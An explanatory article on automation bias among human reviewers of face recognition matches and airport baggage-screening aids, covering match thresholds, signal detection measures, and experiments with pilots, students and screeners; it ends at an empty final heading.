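# Automation bias in face recognition and security screening

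## How a face match reaches an officer, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists have studied it in aviation and in monitoring tasks. It also matters to police officers, border guards and airport screeners, who now start much of their work from a computer's suggestion that two faces match or that a bag holds a weapon. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police run more than 25,000 searches a month against the Police National Database, a shared library of custody photographs. The usual safeguard against a wrong match is a reviewer, meaning anyone who checks the output before someone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on how the reviewer treats the computer's answer, which is already on the screen.

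### From a photograph to a decision

To identify a man filmed stealing a coat, an investigator in England sends a still from the shop's security camera to a colleague trained in face searches, as the Home Office explains in its guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The colleague submits it as the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it, often to a square of 112 or 256 pixels a side. A neural network turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. The software then compares two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score.

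The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes these steps and points out that little detail survives when the image is shrunk. Pores and single hairs disappear, and algorithms typically don't use scars or moles. A person looking at the original photograph can, if it is sharp enough. A mole that appears in only one of the two pictures may be enough to clear someone.

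Face recognition systems use the score differently depending on the job. A passport gate does one-to-one matching. It compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and opens if the score exceeds a match threshold. An officer typically steps in only when the gate rejects someone, so an impostor whom the software accepts may walk through without an officer comparing the two faces.

A one-to-many search compares a shoplifter's picture with every face in a database and returns a candidate list, with the most similar face at the top. When police do this after an event, they call it retrospective facial recognition. According to the National Academies, searches in criminal investigations usually have no similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of faces even if the shoplifter has no photograph on file. In that case every face on the list is wrong, including the one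 ranked first, and the reviewer has to reject them all. A reviewer who wrongly accepts only 1 percent of such faces has about a 40 percent chance of accepting at least one in a list of 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

In Britain, the Police National Database does apply a threshold, and an operator checks the list before passing a match to the investigating officer, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. British forces also use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. If a score is above the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

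### What the threshold trades away

The owner of a system chooses its threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also loses some true ones. No threshold sorts every pair correctly, because two photographs of the same man can score low if one is blurred or if they were taken ten years apart, while two strangers who look alike can score high. A larger database makes false matches more likely, since it contains more strangers who might resemble the person in the probe image.

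The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the trade-off for the software in the Police National Database. Its testers ran 3,513 searches for people with a picture among the roughly 180,000 in a test database, and 3,914 for people without one.

| Match threshold | Person on file: search missed the right face | Person not on file: search returned someone anyway |
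|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes more than nine tenths of the wrong returns and loses less than one percentage point of the right ones. At 0.90 no wrong returns remain, but the loss of right ones reaches about seven percentage points. The test pictures were easy to match because volunteers posed for them, in focus and with the whole face in view. A still from a shop's ceiling camera would score lower even against a photo of the same person, so a strict threshold would lose more true matches.

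In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the database's software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads", according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent, according to DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian. Some of the missing leads probably pointed to the right person and many probably did not, but these percentages don't show how many.

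### Why a score is not a probability

Each developer chooses its own scale for match scores, and no standard fixes what any value means. The National Academies list systems whose scores run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that the two faces belong to one person. The threshold for an alert also doesn't show what share of alerts will be correct. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police, using a threshold of 0.6 for live recognition, received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067, or over 99 percent, were correct.

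Even with the same software and threshold, the chance that a match is right depends on how likely the person was to be in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at the 0.80 setting in the table, and half of the people they are looking for are on file. The software returns the right face about 495 times and a wrong one about 14 times when the person is absent, so about 97 percent of the matches are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 people are on file, it returns about 50 right faces and 26 wrong ones, so only about two in three matches are correct.

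Operators nevertheless treat high scores as strong matches, and the National Academies warn that this can bias the person who then compares the photographs.

### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It can lead to two opposite mistakes. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when a detective receives a candidate list with the wrong man at the top and names him as the suspect. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a baggage scanner that marks suspicious objects fails to mark a knife and the screener clears the bag.

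Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An officer supervising passport gates may have become complacent if, after hours without a fault, they stop glancing at the pairs of photographs on the monitor. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

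People can also rely too little on automation that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley call this "disuse", and they call over-reliance "misuse". An officer shows disuse by waving through a traveller whom a gate has correctly rejected, because the officer believes the gates malfunction all the time.

### Algorithmic bias and confirmation bias

Algorithmic bias in face recognition means that the software errs more often for some groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at a threshold of 0.80, the police software returned a wrong face in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women who were not on file, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men, 0.1 percent for white women and zero for white men. Automation bias concerns how a reviewer then responds to the software's result. The two biases can compound each other because people also tend to be worse at comparing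 faces of a race other than their own.

A British arrest shows how easily algorithmic bias and automation bias can be confused. Thames Valley Police told a man named Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force also said it was not a case of racial profiling, since officers had assessed the images for themselves, Liberty Investigates reported. Both statements could be true, because a biased algorithm can suggest the wrong person and officers can still accept the match after checking the images. The force's explanation doesn't show whether the officers accepted this match because the computer had suggested it or because the two men looked alike.

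Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit a belief one already holds. It can occur without a machine, as when a detective who already suspects a former employee sees the man's features in a blurred still. A face match can also trigger it. Automation bias would explain why a detective accepts the computer's candidate. Once the detective believes the candidate is guilty, confirmation bias would explain why he treats a weak alibi as a lie.

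### Telling reliance from over-reliance

A commission error is not proof of automation bias, because following a machine that is usually right is often sensible. If software judges 98 of every 100 face pairs correctly and an officer working alone judges 85 correctly, the officer will make two errors by always following the software, compared with 15 by always ignoring it. Those two errors may look foolish afterwards, perhaps in court, even though following the software was the better policy.

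Proving automation bias requires a comparison, most directly with people who judge the same pictures unaided. If they reject a false match that people shown the computer's answer accept, the answer caused the error. In a stricter test, each person judges first and then sees the machine's output, and researchers count how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, adopts this measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

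Comparing the reviewer and machine together with the machine alone shows whether the reviewer improves the results. If the two together do worse, the reviewer is overruling the machine too often when it is right. If they make exactly the same errors as the machine, the review isn't correcting any of them, and the reviewer may be deferring to the machine or may be unable to spot its mistakes.

Outside the laboratory, there is rarely a comparison group of people working without the system, so any judgment of over-reliance has to rest on what other evidence was available. If the officer could have seen a tattoo, checked a work rota or opened the bag, and nobody looked, it is fair to call that over-reliance. It may not be fair if the only evidence was two photographs of very similar men.

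Strangers' faces are hard to match even in good photographs. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites earlier research in which people misjudged more than 10 percent of pairs of unfamiliar faces. The National Academies describe a test in which 57 forensic examiners had three months to judge 20 pairs of frontal photographs, and only seven got every pair right. So a reviewer who passes a false match may have looked carefully and still been unable to tell that it was false.

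### Seeing worse and agreeing sooner

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can show how a computer's answer changed someone's judgement, which a simple count of errors cannot. It separates changes in the observer's sensitivity from changes in their response criterion. The theory assumes that each pair of faces gives the observer some impression of likeness, which is stronger on average when both faces belong to one person. The observer answers "same" when the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart the impressions from same-person and different-person pairs are. The response criterion, written c, is where the observer puts the cut-off.

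Researchers calculate both from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the observer calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that the observer also calls "same":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard-normal units, or distances from the middle of a bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A c of zero means no leaning toward either answer, and a negative c means a leaning toward "same".

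Suppose a reviewer working alone has a hit rate of 85 percent and a false alarm rate of 15 percent, which gives a d′ of 2.07 and a c of 0. Then a computer starts labelling pairs as matches, and on those pairs the reviewer's rates rise to 93 and 28 percent. False alarms have nearly doubled, but d′ is still 2.06, so the reviewer tells faces apart as well as before. However, c has fallen to about −0.45, which means the reviewer requires less likeness before agreeing that a pair matches. If the rates had instead become 75 and 25 percent, c would have stayed at 0 and d′ would have dropped to 1.35, which would mean the reviewer had become worse at telling faces apart.

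The remedy depends on whether d′ or c has changed. A fall in d′ suggests distraction, haste or poor images, so more time or a better screen might help. A shift in c suggests that the system's answer is making the reviewer more inclined to agree with it, so hiding the answer until the reviewer has judged might help. Howard and colleagues found a shift in c but no fall in d′ when they put identity labels beside face pairs.

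A shift in c, the reviewer's cut-off, can be reasonable. A "match" from accurate software is evidence, so a reviewer should need somewhat less likeness to agree once it appears. How far the cut-off should move depends on how often the software is right for that kind of picture. If an experimenter makes the labels right only half the time, any shift towards them is a mistake. Quite a large shift may be justified at a passport gate with good lighting and a recent photograph.

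## Flight-simulator and control-room experiments on over-reliance and training

In the 1990s, aviation psychologists found a way to distinguish over-reliance on a computer from an inability to see its mistakes. They gave people instruments that were always right and a computer that was sometimes wrong, and told them so. Anyone who followed the computer when it contradicted the instruments did so with the correct answer on the same screen.

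### A flight task with an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one such experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when a gauge went into the red and another when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

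Half the students used only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated aid, which displayed a message when an event needed a response and recommended what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed twelve times. It missed six events that needed a response, and six times it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

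When the aid displayed nothing, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aid caused the extra omission errors. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, a commission error rate of 65 percent. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

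On average, the students guessed that the aid's recommendations were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. It added roughly 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly, but led to about two fewer on the events it missed and four fewer on those it got wrong. That is an improvement if all errors are equally serious, but not if the rare failures are the most serious, as a missed weapon would be. Students with the aid also did no better at the joystick task, so neglecting their gauges brought no benefit there. This was over-reliance, though checking a gauge is much easier than comparing two strangers' faces.

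### Professional pilots and cues that never appeared

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that experience did not protect professional pilots from omission and commission errors, although pilots have more training and more to lose than students in a psychology experiment. They tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, on simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert, though they later said that such an alert would not be enough on its own to justify a shutdown.

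The pilots' memories may help to explain the contradiction. When Mosier and colleagues asked them how they had reached their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. For example, a pilot who expects a burning engine to run hot might recall a high temperature that no instrument had displayed. The pilots may have misread the instruments at the time or misremembered them afterwards. Either way, an officer who sincerely recalls comparing two faces feature by feature may not have done so, and a record made at the time would be better evidence than the officer's memory.

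Over-reliance also seems to depend on how much the computer leaves the pilot to work out. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to respond to ice forming on the aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Pilots chose correctly more often with either aid than without one, as long as the aid was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

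### Making pilots accountable

Mosier and colleagues also tested a remedy. They made some pilots accountable for their performance, on the theory that people check more when they expect to justify their decisions. Making them accountable had no significant effect.

When the researchers went back through their data, they did find that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely than the others to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

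This second finding is only a correlation. The experimenters could have attributed a difference between the groups to the demand for accountability, because they chose which pilots to hold accountable, but they did not control which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check the instruments, and persuading a careless pilot to feel responsible might change nothing. Pilots who knew they had checked everything may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable. And because the researchers looked for the pattern after the main comparison had failed, it is more likely to be a coincidence than if they had predicted it.

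Similarly, the students in Skitka's experiment who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), but this result has the same weakness. A police force that requires an officer to sign for every match imposes accountability from outside, which made no measurable difference to the pilots.

### Explaining the errors in advance

Skitka's group next tested the effect of instructions, using the same flight task with 144 new students. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations and others that they must. They taught another group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

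Students who had heard about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.31 for those told to check and 3.84 for those who knew only that they could check. Hearing about the errors did not reduce omission errors, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in a journal article. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every message nor working in pairs reduced either kind of error.

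The explanation probably worked better against commission errors because a wrong recommendation arrives at a definite moment, which can remind a student to check the gauges. Nothing prompts a check when a message is missing, so the student has to watch the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid seemed to have taken over.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried letting people experience the failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which controls cabin oxygen, pressure and temperature. The system runs itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. A computer aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the repair steps.

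The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could track which readings each student had looked at. The students also had two side tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students, and feedback from the experimenter made sure they knew. The other half practised with an aid that got all ten right. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

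| Result in the test | Students who met missed alarms in training | Students who only heard the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
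| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made students keep a closer watch while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. But it didn't make them more careful about the aid's diagnoses. They had learned that the alarm was unreliable, and still accepted what the aid displayed after it sounded.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the opposite pattern. Students who saw the aid give false diagnoses in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid displayed no fault. People seem to learn which part of a machine has failed and change how they check only that part. If so, border staff who have practised only with false matches would not become much better at noticing the people a system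 fails to flag.

The experiment was small, with 23 students in the final analysis. The test of commission errors came at the end, after both groups had experienced two missed alarms, so it can't cleanly separate the trained from the untrained. The stronger evidence is that the groups didn't differ in their checking of diagnoses during the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test.

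Students who had only heard the warning improved sharply after the first missed fault. 80 percent of them overlooked it, but only 22 percent overlooked the next. They learned about as much from a failure on the job as the others had learned from a failure in training. However, they had to overlook a real fault to learn this, and an airport screener who learned the same way might let a weapon onto a plane.

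### First and repeated failures

Two years later, in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey from the same laboratory tested how people respond to a false diagnosis when they have already seen one. They had 88 students work on the life-support simulation. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half of them. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final false one.

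Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted the false diagnosis (20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (5 percent). The early failure was of the same kind as the later one, so this result fits the finding that people learn about the particular failure they have experienced.

A longer run of correct diagnoses from the aid did not make students more likely to accept a false one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. If complacency grew with every success, more students should have accepted it after twenty, but the numbers are too small to support much.

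An early failure also affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure, then recovered over roughly 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed high throughout, and they opened 97 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent among students who had seen no early failure. All this happened within a couple of hours, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would last through weeks of ordinary shifts.

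### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much too low. The last student remembered the contradictory readings accurately but accepted the diagnosis anyway and could not give a clear reason.

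Poor memory alone is an unlikely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues had found signs of the same thing in an experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom had one of three versions of the aid. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Only one of the 14 students working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not too hard to diagnose. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was false.

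Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit. Students who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed, which suggests that they kept checking but didn't take in what was on the screen.

For face matching, this makes a computer log weaker proof of review. An officer may not have compared the two photographs even if the log records that both were open on screen for ten seconds.

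### Can training prevent the bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, proposes a model in which characteristics of the person, the situation and the machine interact to produce both complacency and automation bias. The Berlin experiments offer an example of each characteristic: whether a student has seen the aid fail (person), how many side tasks compete for attention (situation), and how reliable the aid is (machine). If these leave too little attention for checking, a student may miss a fault when the alarm stays silent or accept a diagnosis that the readings contradict.

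Reichenbach and colleagues describe how an operator's checking could change over time. Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually has no consequences, and the operator becomes more likely to skip the next one. A failure of the aid makes the operator more likely to check, and their results suggest that one failure has a stronger effect than many successes.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The Berlin results seem to contradict this, since experiencing missed alarms in training cut omission errors at the first missed fault from 80 to 18 percent. Manzey co-authored both the experiment and the review.

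The statement holds if "prevented" means eliminated. Even after training, about one student in five overlooked a fault that the aid had missed, and Skitka's students still followed more than two wrong recommendations in six after hearing exactly what the error was. But training does have an effect, and an agency that took the statement to mean otherwise would give up a useful safeguard.

The kind of training also matters a great deal. Telling people to check the aid did little. Every student in the Berlin experiments heard that warning, and four out of five of those who heard only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Ordinary practice with an aid that is always right gives people no reason to look harder. Seeing the aid fail did change the students' behaviour, but only for the kind of failure they had seen. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include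 failures of every function the machine performs. For a face recognition system, that would mean both false matches and wanted people it fails to flag.

### Excess trust, a mental shortcut or limited attention

Researchers still disagree about what causes the bias. One explanation is that people trust the machine more than it deserves. Bahner and colleagues started from this idea and expected failures to help because failures reduce trust. Some of Skitka's results support it, since students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. (Skitka's report describes this correlation the other way round, apparently by treating estimates of how often the aid failed as estimates of its reliability.)

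But the same students, as a group, underestimated the aid and still followed its mistakes. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust recovered after a failure while checking remained high, which is hard to explain if trust controls checking. A general loss of trust should also have made students who had experienced missed alarms more suspicious of diagnoses. Defenders of the trust explanation can reply that people trust each function of a machine separately, which is how Bahner and colleagues interpreted their own results.

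Mosier and Skitka favour a mental shortcut as the explanation for over-reliance. They describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the computer's answer as a rule of thumb instead of looking for information themselves. On this account, people don't check the gauges, but not necessarily because they trust the computer more.

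Skitka tested this by asking seventy students to imagine flying an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. When they could see what both sources indicated, the students generally followed the more reliable one. This suggests that the commission errors in the flight task came from failing to look at the gauges. It is weaker evidence about real work, where people aren't told how reliable each source is and the emergencies are real.

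When 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor, they leaned towards whichever source called for a shutdown. Their average score was 0.36 when the computer called for it and −0.38 when the gauges did, with positive scores favouring the computer. The aid in the flight task also recommended actions, so some commission errors in that task may have come from a preference for acting over doing nothing. The same preference could make officers more likely to follow an alert from a live face recognition camera, because the alert prompts them to make a stop.

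Limited attention explains many of the same errors as a mental shortcut, since both lead people to skip checks. Limited attention better explains the students who opened all the readings and still missed the contradiction, because a person taking a shortcut has no reason to open them all, while a person whose attention has drifted may open them out of habit. It less easily explains the student who remembered the contradictory readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues allow that several causes may be at work.

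In all these experiments, anyone who took in the readings could clearly see that they contradicted the computer. Alberdi et al. (2009) consider omission errors in computer-assisted cancer detection, where the evidence is a medical image that the reader has to interpret. An airport screener also has to interpret an image, and may miss a knife in an X-ray of a crowded bag even while paying full attention.

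## Airport baggage screeners working with automatic threat detection

An airport screener has a few seconds to look at the X-ray image of a bag and decide whether someone should search it. Many airports set a limit of 15 seconds. The screener is looking for guns, knives and bombs among shoes, chargers and toiletries, and almost never comes across a real one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

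Trained screeners learn to recognise the parts of a complete bomb: a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires. A block of explosive on its own is harder to spot because it often looks like any other organic mass, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security. Software designed to detect explosive material can help screeners find it.

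An aid can mark the suspect area or only flag the bag, leaving the screener to find the reason. Juliana Goh compared the two in a luggage experiment, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (2005). Some participants saw a green circle around the suspect spot, and others saw a green border around the whole image. Participants relied on the circle more appropriately. Greater reliability also improved their performance with the circle but helped little with the border. A circle shows the screener which spot to judge, though it may also draw attention away from the rest of the bag.

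Airports also differ in who acts on the alarm. In most countries a flagged bag goes automatically to a second screener, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. In others, the first screener examines the framed area on the screen and can dismiss the alarm.

### True alarms that screeners dismissed

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) studied what happens when screeners can dismiss alarms. They had 122 airport screeners search simulated cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. The researchers compared three versions of an aid that put red frames around possible explosives, and CASRA gives the figures.

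| Version of the aid | Explosives flagged | Bags without explosives flagged | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to airport machines of the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms, more misses | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match, even though the screeners did not always accept true alarms and dismiss false ones. With the first version, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so screener and aid together found fewer bare explosives than the aid would have found alone. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, or false-alarm fatigue. After many false alarms, people start to dismiss alarms, including true ones.

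The screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't ignoring the aid at random. They cleared most of the false alarms. The first version of the aid flagged four times as many harmless bags as the other two, but the screeners sent a similar share of harmless bags for a search with all three versions, and only slightly more than with no aid.

When the aid missed a complete bomb, the screeners usually found it themselves. Every group detected between 79 and 88 percent of complete bombs, even when the aid flagged only about a fifth of them. Bare explosives were much harder to find without help, so screeners were less likely to catch those the aid missed.

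Dismissing the alarms on bare explosives is a form of disuse. It is understandable, because the framed area often looked harmless and, with about seven in ten alarms false, usually was. It was still a bad policy, because a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search.

### Why most alarms are false

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that modern multi-view machines detect 75 to 90 percent of explosives and raise false alarms on 6 to 20 percent of bags. (Huegli is spelled Hügli in the 2020 study.) At a real checkpoint, most alarms would be false even with a better detector.

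In this hypothetical example, 100,000 bags pass through a detector that flags 90 percent of bags with explosives and 5 percent of bags without them. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed share of bags that contain explosives.

| Assumed share of bags with explosives | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8,100 | 4,550 | 64% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
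| 0.01% | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The first row is close to the 2020 experiment, where the figures for the three aids imply that roughly 9 percent of the images contained explosives. The second is closer to daily work at an airport that tests its staff with simulated explosives, which CASRA estimates appear in 1 to 2 percent of X-ray images. The last row is a guess at a checkpoint without tests, and its share of images with explosives is probably still far too high for real bombs. At that rate, a screener would see more than 500 false alarms for every true one.

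Screeners in the experiment dismissed half of the true alarms on bare explosives when about 30 percent of all alarms were correct. A smaller share of alarms would be correct at an airport, so screeners there might dismiss even more of the true ones. However, screeners at work face real consequences for missing a bomb, which the experiment could not reproduce.

The Hügli study recommends giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half of them are correct. CASRA advises telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a second search, which removes the choice they were making badly. Searching every flagged bag again seems feasible without extra staff if the machine flags about 5 percent of bags, but not if it flags 20 percent. Computed tomography machines, which build a three-dimensional image, may bring false alarms below 5 percent.

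Screeners would still have to examine every image themselves, because explosives detectors aren't designed to find guns or knives and also miss some bombs. The 2020 experiment did not test whether screeners would keep looking as carefully once decisions about explosives were automated.

### A frame in the wrong place

Huegli and colleagues tested what happens when the aid frames a harmless object while the real threat lies elsewhere in the bag. They recruited 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had 15 seconds to judge each of 534 realistic colour images, 24 percent of which contained a bomb, gun or knife.

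The aid detected only explosives. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms. These false alarms were all on bags with no threat for one group of screeners, all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame for another, and an equal mix for a third. The researchers told all the screeners how often the aid detected bombs and gave false alarms, and that a bag with a frame might contain a gun or knife elsewhere.

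Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower when some of the frames were misplaced. Only half of the knives in this condition were in bags with a misplaced frame, so the drop for those bags may have been larger. The detection rate for guns fell less, probably because guns are larger and easier to recognise.

The screeners recognised most of the wrong alarms, so believing the aid does not explain the missed knives. They may have looked at the frame, decided that the object inside was harmless and failed to search the rest of the bag properly. Response times did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the screeners did not give up sooner. Time spent on the frame may have left less time for the rest of the bag, but confirming this would have required eye tracking.

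In such an error, the screener correctly rejected the aid's suggestion but still missed the knife. A second reviewer might misread this as automation bias because the aid was also wrong. Teaching screeners to distrust the aid's frames would not help much if the frames cause misses by capturing attention.

Ordinary false alarms caused few problems. No group of screeners wrongly rejected more than 7 percent of harmless bags, which was the aid's false alarm rate. Screeners also did well when the aid missed a bomb. Every group found at least 90 percent of the bombs, although the aid had framed only 75 percent. Even if screeners accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60 percent of the unframed bombs. There was little sign of over-reliance, and Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners could hardly become complacent when only 48 of the aid's 80 alarms were right.

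Students seem more vulnerable than screeners to misplaced frames. In a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues summarise, students searched black-and-white images of bags for knives. Correct cues helped them, especially when the aid was highly reliable, but they missed most of the knives when the aid marked the wrong place. The larger effect may be due to the students' lack of training, or to the black-and-white images, since colour makes threats easier to see. It may also be because the aid was meant to detect knives, so a misplaced cue implied that the knife was in the marked area.

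### An alarm with no location, under time pressure

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested the other kind of aid, which classifies the bag as a whole. Their 45 participants were novices. A green or red border around each image showed whether the aid had found a threat, and participants had 5 or 10 seconds to decide for themselves. They viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they had searched.

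Half of the bags contained a gun or knife. Each participant judged 120 bags with the aid and 120 without it. On the 120 aided bags, the aid gave 16 false alarms and missed two threats, making it 85 percent accurate.

The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3 to 86.3 percent. Participants found about 90 percent of the threats with or without the aid, but they cleared about 83 percent of the harmless bags with it, compared with 87 percent without it. Their ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart did not change measurably, but their response criterion shifted, and they needed less evidence to call a bag dangerous. Because most of the aid's errors were false alarms, this shift led to some commission errors.

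They also searched less of the harmless bags when they had the aid. That could lead to omission errors if a green border appeared on a bag with a knife in it. Each person saw only two such bags, both near the end of a block of trials, so the experiment can't show how often this happened.

Time pressure reduced accuracy more than the aid did. Accuracy was 90.4 percent with 10 seconds per bag and 83.7 percent with 5, mainly because participants missed more threats when they had less time. But they did not rely on the aid more, as people in earlier studies had. Rieger and colleagues suggest that those studies used more severe time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid.

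Whether participants should have relied more on the aid depends on how much time they had. On a measure similar to d′, the aid alone scored 2.59. Participants with 10 seconds averaged 2.81, so they had good reason to trust their own judgment. Those with 5 seconds averaged only 1.96 and would probably have done better by giving the aid more weight. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* likewise found that people use an aid's advice less effectively than they ideally could.

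### How airports insert fictional threats

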